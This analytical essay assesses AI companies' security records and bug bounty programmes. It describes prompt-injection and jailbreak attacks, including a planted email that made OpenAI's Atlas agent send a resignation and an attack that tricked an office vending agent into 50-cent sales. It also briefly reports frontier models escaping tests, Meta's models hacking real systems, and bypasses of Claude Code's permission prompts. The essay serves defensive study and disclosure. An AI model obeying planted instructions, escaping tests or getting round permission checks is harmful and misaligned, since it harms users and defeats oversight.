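A flaw's age alone is a poor sign of weak security, though old flaws do suggest that a company's reviews keep missing something. Flaws in OpenBSD survived for years even though its developers were security-minded, while a product launched last spring can't contain a five-year-old mistake of its own, however careless its makers were. A better measure is how long a company left a flaw in place after it had a remedy or a clear reason to look. Microsoft does badly on this measure because its signing key was overdue for replacement, and replacing it required no new discovery.

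By this measure, the forum's image library is only mild evidence of neglect. A fix had existed since the previous year, but it wasn't labelled as a security fix, so Discourse had little reason to hurry and OpenAI had even less.

The login flaw matters more, and OpenAI has not said when it began. If somebody changed a setting the week before, it was a slip any company could make. But if the flaw dates from when OpenAI first let people log in to the forum with their accounts, several rounds of review presumably missed a route from a public website to staff accounts.

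### How candid the public account is

A candid account tells readers what the flaw was, when it began, whom it could have affected, whether anyone exploited it, and how the company knows. Companies with weak security have more to hide, and companies without good records can't answer some of these questions even if they want to. Microsoft's inaccurate explanation of how it lost its key was a sign of both problems.

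OpenAI handled the 2023 forum break-in poorly. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, it did not tell the public because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. That is a reasonable test for deciding whether to warn customers, but a bad one for a company whose designs might interest foreign governments, because it lets the company keep the theft of its own secrets private.

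OpenAI did only slightly better in 2026. It confirmed Hacktron's findings, paid for the login flaw and thanked the researchers. However, it has not publicly described that flaw, as The Hacker News points out, and it did not answer Plumb's request for comment. A company may have good reason to withhold details while other people still run vulnerable software, as they did with the image library. That reason hardly applies to a login system that OpenAI alone operates and had already fixed.

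Disclosing incidents can also make a company look worse than competitors that stay silent. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that their models had escaped from tests. KQED warned that silence from others, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, didn't necessarily mean they had had no such incidents. No rule in force required them to disclose one, although California requires companies to disclose breaches of personal data. By late August, Axios had reported that Meta's models had also hacked real systems during tests, so ranking Meta above OpenAI in July for its clean record would have rewarded its silence.

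### Scoring the case

| Sign | Score for OpenAI | What could change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Who found it first | Mixed: prompt reporters, but an excluded route | Evidence that an attacker had used the route earlier |
| Time to contain and repair | Good | Slower answers to researchers without contacts at OpenAI |
| Return of the root cause | Unclear | Details of what OpenAI changed, and more time |
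| Reach | Bad | Proof that reviewers would have stopped a malicious change |
| Noticing | No score | OpenAI's alerts from 25 July |
| Age | Unclear | The date when the login flaw began |
| Candour | Mixed | A full explanation from OpenAI |

A good score on one of these signs does not cancel a bad score on another. OpenAI's 14-hour repair time is counted from Hacktron's report, which a thief would not have sent. Against a thief, OpenAI would have depended on noticing the intrusion and on limits to what one account could open. Those two signs should therefore weigh most in judging whether its security is weak. Repair time is better evidence of whether disclosure works at OpenAI, and in this case it did.

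So Trent is right that OpenAI's logins were poorly designed, at least on 25 July. Fredrikson may also be right that the company wasn't neglecting security in general, since one case can't refute him. Several more flaws with similar reach would be the best evidence against him, especially if OpenAI's own staff had found none of them.

The most important missing fact is whether anyone else used the login flaw before Hacktron did. OpenAI could probably find out if its records go back far enough. If they don't, OpenAI has fixed the flaw but can't establish who had already used it, as was the case for Microsoft after its key was stolen.

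## When the flaw lies in how the model behaves

A recurring flaw counts against a company that could have removed its root cause. Nobody yet knows how to remove the root cause of prompt injection, in which a model obeys text that an outsider has planted in an email or web page. Jailbreaks, which get a model to produce what its safeguards should block, are just as persistent. A tenth prompt injection in the same product is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness than a tenth flaw that lets a stranger run commands through the product's code.

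### Why one kind of injection has a cure

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* compares the problem with a much older flaw in websites. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published the article on the NCSC's site in December 2025.

SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose a shop's website pastes the name a customer types into an SQL command that looks up orders. In an SQL injection attack, someone types part of a command instead of a name, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the name, so the database treats the name as data whatever it contains. Once the shop has rewritten a query this way, that query is permanently safe from SQL injection. The shop can then search its code for other vulnerable queries.

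A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives the company's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, and predicts the next token. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve it. The model has no firm rule for treating the recruiter's sentence as a command and the candidate's only as material to assess.

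Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, label outside text as data, or add a detector for suspicious text. Each makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the CV, but none guarantees that it won't. An attacker can reword a phrase that a filter blocks, so a company can block every case it learns about and still have the same class of flaw. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries stop SQL injection.

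SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010. Although it can be fixed, it took a decade of break-ins before safer defaults made it rare. A company that still had the flaw after that was ignoring a known fix. The same isn't true of a company whose model sometimes follows a planted instruction in 2026, because that flaw has no complete fix.

This excuse doesn't apply to every flaw in an AI product. The three Codex flaws that researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 were mistakes in ordinary code, and OpenAI could correct each of them.

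### How much harder the attacks have become

OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion about its Atlas browser, whose agent can click and type in websites where the user is logged in. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which OpenAI also published that December, says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams.

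OpenAI had trained a model to attack its Atlas agent, letting the model test each attack in a simulation and improve it. One resulting attack was an email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the new attacks and released the improved version to all Atlas users.

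This kind of training has made attacks much harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks planted in outside material, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 18 attempts for an even chance of fooling the older model at least once, and about 330 for the newer one. That is a large improvement, but a login page that accepted wrong passwords at the newer model's rate, one in 476, would be considered broken, and an attacker can easily send 330 emails.

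Real attackers may do better than this because they can learn from their failures, or worse because they may be less skilled than OpenAI's attacking model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) cautions that such rates measure attempts in a test, not the probability of a real breach.

Outside tests also show progress. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected attacks on OpenAI's models. Within 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports that in another Gray Swan test, the attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Opus 5. The two tests may have used different attacks, so these figures don't show which company's model is safer.

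The best result so far also comes from Opus 5. Citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published in July, The Decoder reports that no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Anthropic had found that attacks on the older Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without extra safeguards and 1.4% with the newest ones.

No successful attacks in 129 scenarios is impressive, but it doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, a 2.3% success rate would still produce no successes about one time in 20. Attackers will also look for scenarios that the testers didn't include. For most users, a flaw that attackers can rarely exploit may soon be about as good as one that has been fixed, but not for someone an attacker is willing to target thousands of times.

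### Limiting the damage

Some injections will succeed, so a better sign of a company's care is how little a successful one can do, rather than whether researchers ever find one. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) takes this approach. It compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. Employers expect that customers will sometimes fool the worker, so the computer system caps refunds however convincing the customer's story is.

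An attacker needs a way to influence the agent and a harmful action the agent can take. A company can't stop an email assistant from reading strangers' emails, but it can restrict what the assistant does next. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, a separate check is meant to detect this and either ask the user or block the transfer. OpenAI says most attacks it knows of fail earlier, because the model refuses.

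David C recommends a stricter rule, which came out of a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing text from somebody, it should have only that person's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's email couldn't open the user's files, because the stranger couldn't open them either. This would stop many attacks, but it would also prevent the agent from looking up a price in the user's files to answer a new customer's question, which is the sort of job people want agents to do.

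An agent called Vendy ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. According to TechRepublic, OpenAI's attacking model, GPT-Red, got Vendy to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. A minimum price in the machine's ordinary code would have prevented the 50-cent offer even if GPT-Red had completely fooled Vendy.

Asking the user to confirm risky actions is a weaker protection, because people who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. It is weaker still if it relies on the model to ask. OpenAI tested Astra on deliberately tricky office tasks, with and without written instructions about when to seek approval. The instructions cut unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but Astra's data-leak rate was 4.3% without them and 4.5% with them. The tasks were difficult because of ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, not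 planted text, but the results are still a good reason to prefer limits that don't depend on the model.

The strictest limits remove features. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (February 2026) announced Lockdown Mode as an optional setting for organisations, and the company extended it to personal accounts in June. The setting switches off ChatGPT's agent and its live connections to other services, and limits browsing to stored copies of web pages. An injected instruction then has far fewer ways to send data to an attacker. OpenAI says most users don't need the setting.

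An outsider can check much of this without counting injections, by looking at which accounts an agent can access by default, which actions are blocked by ordinary code, and where the agent can send data. If an injection can make one company's agent write a bad summary and another's forward a whole mailbox, the models may be equally vulnerable to injection, but the second company has given its agent more power to do harm.

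It is also fair to count repeated failures of these limits against a company. If researchers keep finding ways to send private data past the same check, the root cause may be in code the company can rewrite.

### Releasing an agent with a known weakness

Some critics argue that a company shouldn't get credit for limiting a danger it chose to create. After OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could change what its agent did. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security said it was reasonable to doubt whether the trade-off made sense for everyday users. He said that ordinary browsers treat web pages as untrusted, whereas browser agents let a page's content influence what they do. George Chalhoub of University College London warned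 that an injection could turn a helpful agent into a means of attacking its own user.

David C's advice partly supports them. If a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after a company has limited the damage, it may not be a good place to use a language model. On this view, the company makes the important security decision when it chooses what the agent will be able to do, before any researcher looks for a flaw.

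OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some features that connect to the internet and concedes that the industry's protections don't yet fully deal with the dangers. It argues that users should be able to decide for themselves. It also advises people to keep the Atlas agent logged out of their accounts when it doesn't need access, and to give it narrow instructions. This is good advice, but it leaves much of the work to users, many of whom have never heard of prompt injection.

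The Decoder calls OpenAI's comparison with online scams misleading. One reason to agree is that OpenAI designs the agent and decides which accounts it can open, whereas a bank can't redesign customers who fall for scams.

Releasing such agents can still be reasonable, just as people find email worth having even though it brings scams into almost every office. The objection is much weaker for an agent that reads public pages and can't send anything than for one with access to a user's mailbox and bank. It is also weaker now than when Atlas came out, because attacks succeed far less often in tests. But OpenAI decided to release Atlas in 2025, before these improvements, and Eriksen's doubts were reasonable given the evidence at the time. A company that releases an agent in these circumstances can't fairly blame each later injection on bad luck.

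### Why jailbreaks are different

A prompt injection attack comes from a stranger and usually harms the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and any harm usually falls on other people. Limiting an agent's access to accounts does little to limit the harm from a jailbreak, because the danger is often the text the model writes.

It is also hard to draw the line between allowed and forbidden output. A paragraph about how a poison affects the body could help a nurse or a murderer. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, add separate filters called classifiers that check conversations, and watch for accounts that repeatedly try to get round these safeguards. As with injections, each measure makes an attack less likely to succeed, but a new wording could still work.

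Companies can still judge jailbreaks by their consequences. Getting a chatbot to swear matters very little, but a universal jailbreak that produces detailed help with a biological weapon is much more serious. A total that counts each as one jailbreak is therefore nearly useless as a measure of danger.

### What 264 companies accept

Companies disagree about whether flaws in a model's behaviour count as security flaws. Piao and colleagues read the reporting policies of 264 AI companies, chosen from product lists kept by the research firm Gartner. They found that 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had an unpaid disclosure programme, 8% gave only a contact address, and 36% had no reporting channel. Just 18% mentioned AI risks. Among companies that make models, about half mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no channel.

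Piao and colleagues sorted the companies by how they treat reports about AI:

| Approach | Companies | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 9 encourage such reports and explain what they want, 29 add AI to their ordinary rules, and 8 offer a separate, unpaid channel |
| Silent | 115 | They accept reports but don't mention AI flaws |
| Restrictive | 103 | 96 have no channel for any report, and 7 refuse reports about AI |

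The label "restrictive" is a little unfair to the 96 companies, most of which may never have thought about the matter. "Silent" companies can still fix AI flaws. The coding tool Cursor, for example, fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code, although its policy didn't mention AI. The groups are also approximate, since 46 proactive companies and 7 that refuse AI reports make 53, but only 48 policies mentioned AI.

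The policies agree most when they describe a flaw by its effect on data or access, and least when they describe it by what the model writes. These are the numbers of times that policies put some common types in or out of scope:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting round permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Copying a model through its answers (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
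| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, and a company that doesn't list prompt injection may still pay for a report of one that leaks data. This would be sensible, because leaked emails harm a customer just as much whether the attacker used SQL or a prompt.

Of 33 bounty programmes that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less.

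### Why companies turn reports away

Eight companies gave the most common reason, that the reporter couldn't show enough harm. Seven said the model was behaving as they expected. Five, including Meta, objected that such results are hard to reproduce, and four thought the risk was low. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Two companies, including OpenAI, said they couldn't fix such problems directly.

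Some of these reasons are good. A company that paid for every jailbreak could pay for the same weakness thousands of times in different words, without being able to remove it. That justifies limiting payments but not refusing information. A company that can't fix a weakness directly has even more need to know how people are exploiting it, so that it can adjust its filters or remove a dangerous feature. Google's point about the user's own session doesn't apply to a user who wants the answer in order to hurt other people.

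Policies have changed quickly. Piao and colleagues found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025, more than half of them about scope. In the first, Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty in December 2018. Seven companies made changes in 2023 and at least 20 in 2024. Companies were often slow to respond to research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company in the study clearly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

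At least one early date looks doubtful. According to the study, the software company Asana was accepting reports of prompt injection in 2020, but David C says the term dates from 2022.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents involving these companies in a public database of AI failures. The database covers any harm from an AI system, including discriminatory decisions as well as break-ins. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted vulnerability reports about these problems. The database relies heavily on news stories, so it probably overcounts embarrassing chatbot answers and undercounts thefts that nobody noticed. The researchers suggest that companies at least track trends in offensive output and give people a way to report it, but they don't ask companies to pay for these reports.

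### Bounties for model behaviour

OpenAI was one of the companies with a separate, unpaid channel when the study's data ended. In March 2026, it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty alongside its bounty for conventional flaws (OpenAI, 2026). The new programme accepts reports of prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, and of some other harmful actions by agents, even if they don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. Jailbreaks remain out of scope. Researchers may get a reward for other problems if they show a direct path to user harm and a specific fix.

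Under OpenAI's rules, an injection must work at least half the time to qualify. Some threshold is useful because a model can respond differently to the same text, and staff can't investigate every odd result. But half is a high threshold. If 1,000 people's agents read an email with an injection that works one time in ten, the injection will hijack about 100 of them and still not qualify. As models get more resistant, more of the remaining attacks will probably fall below the threshold.

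OpenAI has a private programme for the most dangerous jailbreaks. In July 2026, it doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak that defeats a set biological safety challenge, from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The new reward is ten times what OpenAI paid for the flaw in ChatGPT's shared links. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past its classifiers and reveals detailed information about biological threats. Anthropic gives accepted researchers free access to a model for testing and a set of harmful questions that the jailbreak must get the model to answer. It pays according to how detailed and accurate the answers are. In May 2025, Anthropic ran an earlier, invitation-only round that offered researchers up to $25,000 for attacks on unreleased classifiers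 (Anthropic, 2025). Finding weaknesses before release is especially valuable when nobody can completely remove them afterwards.

Under the programme's strict non-disclosure agreement, participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's permission to publish any jailbreak, even one the company has already dealt with. They also can't describe the classifiers or the questions.

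Secrecy is easier to justify here than with flaws in code. Publishing an old attack on code does little harm once every customer has the fix, but a blocked jailbreak may work again after small changes, or work on another company's model, and the harm could be very great. Anthropic could still publish how many universal jailbreaks people had found, how long each had worked and how quickly it responded, without revealing the methods. Without those figures, a year with no published jailbreaks could mean that nobody succeeded or that everyone who did had signed the agreement.

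### Flaws that several companies share

Suppose Ines finds a jailbreak that works on models from four companies. She would have to find each company's reporting channel, check its rules and fill in its form, and she might not know that a fifth company's model had the same weakness. Apps make reporting harder still, because many are built on another company's model, which the app's maker can't fix.

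*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a broader system. According to Piao and colleagues, it called for standard reports, legal protection for researchers, and a way to pass reports along the supply chain to everyone affected.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned part of this into a working tool. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC, and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers didn't know which channels existed. The forms ranged from 7 fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on one from MITRE, a US research organisation. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. They found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with their competitors, even when the same flaw might affect those competitors.

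FLARE-AI defines "flaw" more broadly than security specialists do. It accepts reports of anything that violates a safety or security policy or has other undesirable effects, even if nobody intended harm. The first questions on the form are whether the problem has already hurt anyone, whether somebody could misuse it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even keeping the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the reporter sees only the questions relevant to the case. Six answers are required, and a longer report can have up to 30.

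Ines could then download her report or send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and databases. The tool suggests recipients based on the model she names, and the report is in a format their software can read. FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports.

The tool should save researchers effort, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes with security researchers, which helped them clarify confusing terms and add missing options. They acknowledge that gathering information about unfixed flaws could attract attackers. Sending the method for a biological jailbreak to dozens of organisations could be worse than sending it only to the few whose models it affects.

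The experts consulted included staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Anthropic's agreement requires researchers in its bounty programme to get its permission before warning a competitor that a jailbreak they found also works on the competitor's model. Anthropic could allow private warnings to other affected developers while still forbidding publication.

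## The programmes that frontier AI developers run

Anthropic is much less secretive about conventional software flaws than about jailbreaks. A researcher who finds a conventional flaw in an Anthropic product and a similar one in a competitor's can report the second to the competitor without asking Anthropic, which promises never to try to restrict such reports. Anthropic and OpenAI both run public bounties for conventional flaws. They also search their own systems and bring in outside testers, but the public can see much less of that work.

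### OpenAI's bounty

When OpenAI launched its bounty in April 2023, hundreds of people signed up and found 14 flaws within 24 hours (Pringle, 2023, *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'*). By mid-June OpenAI had accepted 50. The news-summary site Particle News puts the total at 409 by the spring of 2026. If that is right, the rate fell from about 25 a month in the first two months to about 11 afterwards.

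Maillart and colleagues found a similar decline in other companies' bounties, so the decline at OpenAI isn't evidence that its products became safer. OpenAI also released Codex and the Atlas browser during those years, which gave researchers much more to search.

OpenAI raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) says this reward is for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings". The maximum is a poor guide to what a serious report usually earns. In 2026 OpenAI paid $5,000 for a report of the flaw in ChatGPT's shared links and $6,500 for Hacktron's report of a route into OpenAI's code.

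OpenAI's November 2026 changes should matter more to most researchers. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The largest base reward is still $100,000, and bonuses can raise the total to $172,000.

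OpenAI multiplies the base reward for a high-quality report, reasoning that a reliable proof of concept helps engineers isolate the flaw and write a fix. It also has a five-tier loyalty scheme, which may help it keep experienced researchers who would otherwise move on to newer bounties. Short campaigns will offer extra money to people who test newly launched features.

OpenAI is applying the new rates to reports it hasn't yet paid for, and topping up awards from the 30 days before the announcement. The researchers who found the shared-link flaw may get more, since OpenAI fixed it only on 26 October. Hacktron's award was paid on 1 September, too early for a top-up.

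The new rates are competitive but not extraordinary. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, pays invited researchers in a permanent tier $20,000 for high-severity flaws and at least $30,000 for critical ones (GitHub, 2026). It also promises them faster responses and closer contact with its engineers. SecurityWeek reports that Google is restructuring its rewards to favour complex memory-safety flaws. These are mistakes in how a program uses memory, and they can let an attacker take control of the program.

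Since November 2025 OpenAI has also had a policy for assigning CVE numbers to flaws in its own products. It lists the published records on its trust portal, a website for security documents. But it assigns them only to exploitable flaws that it considers important, and never to misconfigurations. If OpenAI left a database open to the internet, as DeepSeek did, the mistake would be a misconfiguration, so it would almost certainly not appear in the list.

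### Anthropic's bounty

Anthropic began with an unpaid disclosure programme on HackerOne in August 2024. Under the first rules, researchers could not discuss any flaw outside the programme without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic had fixed it. By 2026 Anthropic said it fully supported researchers' right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing, but researchers still had to wait for its written notice before publishing.

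Anthropic narrowed its legal promise to researchers in September 2024. Under its first rules, it treated compliant research as authorised and promised to make that known if someone else sued the researcher. It replaced this with a promise not to take legal action itself, and made itself the only judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

On 7 May 2026 Anthropic (2026) closed its unpaid programme to new reports and sent researchers to its paid bounty. The bounty pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. A report may earn $100 if it leads Anthropic to change its documentation, or if a third party fixes the flaw with Anthropic's help.

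For the first month after Anthropic releases a product as a beta or research preview, it treats reports about that product as "non-core", which presumably means lower rewards. OpenAI's campaigns instead offer bonuses for testing new features. Anthropic's staff may already be fixing many of the flaws in an unfinished product, so the rule could save money on flaws the company would have found anyway. But it also gives researchers a reason to wait a month before reporting, as hackers once saved up flaws in test versions of Internet Explorer until Microsoft would credit them. The risk that somebody else will report first should discourage most people from waiting, but not someone who thinks nobody else has noticed the flaw.

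The rules also contain a notice about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Claude Code asks users for permission before it runs certain commands, and researchers have found ways to bypass this step. Anthropic says that it is working on a "more holistic fix", and that it will probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix will cover them.

This is what a company should do about a recurring root cause, and Anthropic deserves credit for telling researchers before they spend time on it. In the notice, Anthropic also admits that a known class of flaw was still unfixed. The notice will make the count of paid reports misleading, because the count will fall as soon as researchers stop looking for these flaws, before users are any safer.

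Another notice concerns a setting that lets Claude Code edit files without asking. Other software on the computer may then run the edited files. Anthropic doesn't consider this a vulnerability, because the user chose the setting. That is reasonable if users understand the danger, but someone who lets an assistant edit files may not realise that this can also let it run code.

Anthropic's rules are unclear about widely known flaws in outside software. One passage says Anthropic will decide case by case during the first seven days after an official fix, while another excludes such flaws for the first 30 days. A researcher who reports one on the tenth day can't tell which rule applies.

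### How the two bounties compare

OpenAI and Anthropic exclude model behaviour from these bounties and run separate programmes for it. In its 2024 bounty rules, OpenAI still extended its safe harbour to research on model behaviour, though it would not pay for most of the findings.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Bugcrowd | HackerOne |
| Paid | Yes, since April 2023 | Yes, after an unpaid programme that began in August 2024 |
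| Top reward | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | No maximum in the written rules |
| Main exclusions | Model behaviour, the help forum run by Discourse | Model behaviour, account takeovers, hijacked dependencies, deceiving staff, overloading servers |
| Safe harbour | Yes, in the 2024 rules | Yes, if Anthropic decides that the researcher acted in good faith |
| Promised response | Aims to acknowledge reports within three business days | Acknowledges reports within three business days |
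| CVE records | For software that it distributes, but generally not for flaws on its servers | No policy in the bounty rules |

An acknowledgement within three days is useful, but it commits the company to very little. OpenAI says it will investigate and share progress when there is something noteworthy. Anthropic promises to investigate and repair flaws "promptly", but doesn't give a number of days. It went slightly further in its old unpaid programme, where it promised to confirm its repair plan "within an established timeline" where applicable, but it left those words out of the bounty.

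Anthropic is stricter with other companies than with itself. In November 2026 it shortened the time it gives them before publishing flaws in their software from 90 days to 30 for severe flaws and 45 for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). If 30 days is long enough for another company to fix a severe flaw, Anthropic could reasonably accept the same target for fixing its own.

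### The attacks that bounties leave out

Several of Anthropic's exclusions match ways that people have got into AI companies. The rules exclude dependency hijacking, in which an attacker takes over outside code that a company downloads. The TanStack attack, which reached two OpenAI employees' devices, also came through outside code. The rules exclude compromises involving an insider, and one of the people who used Mythos without permission was a contractor. They also forbid attacks on anyone else's account. Hacktron entered an OpenAI employee's account, and researchers who did the same at Anthropic would have broken the rules.

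These exclusions are reasonable. A company can't invite thousands of strangers to trick its staff, and somebody who corrupts a public code library to win a bounty could harm everyone who uses it. As a result, though, the bounty provides almost no evidence about the excluded attacks. Anthropic could receive no reports of insider compromises for ten years and still be very vulnerable to them.

A company can narrow this gap, as Microsoft does, by paying for reports of some flaws in other organisations' software that its services depend on. Microsoft's approach would have covered a flaw like the one in the forum's image library if Microsoft had used that software. Microsoft doesn't have to authorise attacks on another company's servers, because researchers can test a free library on their own machines.

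For the other excluded attacks, a company has to rely on its own staff or hired testers, who can agree in advance which employees they may try to trick and when to stop.

### OpenAI's search of its own systems

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a sprint in which more than 250 people, working across more than 100 service areas, used the company's models to look for flaws. OpenAI has since turned the sprint into a continuous operation it calls the Defense Factory.

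Agents first build an inventory of OpenAI's systems and the teams that own them. They scan the code for possible flaws and add the results to existing vulnerability reports. Next they try to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the system, which they discard afterwards so that one test can't affect the next. They assign confirmed flaws to the teams responsible. Codex then writes a patch and tests whether it stops the attack without breaking anything else. People review the important changes, and a further check tests whether the fix works once it is running.

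OpenAI published several results:

- The agents identified 37% of the findings as duplicates.
- They reproduced 19.5% of the findings on a running system.
- After that test, the false-positive rate was 0.81%.
- Teams accepted 90.6% of the flaws that the agents assigned to them.
- Engineers later withdrew 0.53% of the fixes.

If OpenAI calculated the first two figures from the same findings, about 370 of every 1,000 findings were duplicates and about 195 worked when the agents tried them. The rest would include false alarms, as well as real flaws that the agents could not test because the copy was missing part of the system. So a company or researcher that announces 1,000 findings from an AI scanner may have far fewer confirmed vulnerabilities.

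The overlap between a red team's list of flaws and a bounty's can be used to estimate how many flaws remain, but only if the two searches are independent. The 37% can't be used this way because the agents were mostly using the same models on the same code, and would naturally find the same flaws more than once.

On the first day of the sprint, OpenAI's teams closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues. That is impressive, but issues that could be closed in a day had probably been waiting for someone's attention rather than for difficult engineering. Some were probably known already, because the teams began by gathering existing findings into one list, while others may have been discovered that morning. OpenAI doesn't say how many flaws it found in total, how old they were or how many were still open when the sprint ended, all of which would be much more useful to know than how many it closed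 on the first day.

OpenAI is fairly open about what went wrong. The agents' early severity ratings were too broad and changed with the wording of their instructions. Staff had to stop sending flaws to teams until the agents got better at recognising duplicates. Later checks showed that some patches had been merged into the code but were not yet running on all of OpenAI's machines.

As in the TanStack incident, OpenAI had a fix but was slow to deploy it everywhere. Encouragingly, the company now checks for this. But when a check finds that a fix isn't working, the system doesn't yet reopen the case automatically, because OpenAI is still working out how to allow for normal delays.

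All these figures come from OpenAI, which has a commercial reason to publish them. Its account ends by inviting other companies to use its Codex Security tool and to apply for its cyber models. The admissions make the account more believable, but nobody outside the company has checked the figures.

### Firms that OpenAI has hired

In March 2025 OpenAI announced that the security company SpecterOps was carrying out simulated attacks on OpenAI's office, cloud and production systems. OpenAI said the work was continuous and was meant both to find flaws and to improve its detection of intruders. This tests detection better than a bounty does, because a hired team can stay quiet for weeks to see whether anyone notices, while bounty hunters usually report what they've done within hours.

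Hacktron reached OpenAI's internal code 16 months later. SpecterOps may never have had permission to test the forum, since it was on Discourse's server. SpecterOps may also have reported the login flaw without OpenAI fixing it, or the flaw may have been newer than the last test. These explanations imply very different things about OpenAI's security, and OpenAI hasn't published anything that would show outsiders which is correct.

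On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from another company, Cathedral, would join its next security sprint. They will work alongside OpenAI's staff, using OpenAI's models to attack its defences. Outsiders may try things that OpenAI's employees wouldn't think of. But if both groups use the same models, they may also miss the same flaws. This is Sprague's worry about adding more AI to a search without adding variety. The announcement quotes Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, who says OpenAI is "setting an important example". Kliger's company is OpenAI's partner, and he spoke before the sprint started, so his praise isn't an assessment of OpenAI's security.

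Four days later, OpenAI announced that it would also work with Hacktron. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026), the researchers will test whether OpenAI's systems are secure when they interact with outside services. Hacktron had broken in through such a connection, which the bounty's rules had put off limits. Hiring Hacktron suggests that, within eight weeks of the researchers publishing their account, OpenAI had recognised the broader root cause behind that break-in and the shared-link flaw.

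The public may learn less from Hacktron under this arrangement, although OpenAI will probably learn more. In September, Hacktron was an outside critic that could publish what it had found. It now has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, and hired testers normally need their client's permission to publish.

OpenAI also funds outside security research. In the first two years of its grant programme, it reviewed over a thousand applications and funded 28 projects, on subjects such as prompt injection and writing secure code. These projects may help the whole field, but they don't test OpenAI's own systems.

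### Protecting the models themselves

The developers' safety frameworks cover model weights separately. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and which protections it will add if a model has them. A company that follows one should guard a model more closely the more harm a thief could do with it.

Anthropic published its first framework, the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In December 2025 it added a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers how it protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. It uses this second framework to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and with other regulations. Anthropic says it protects its models with two-party controls, which normally means that nobody can get access without a second person's approval. It also checks each user's access individually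 and requires more than a password to log in.

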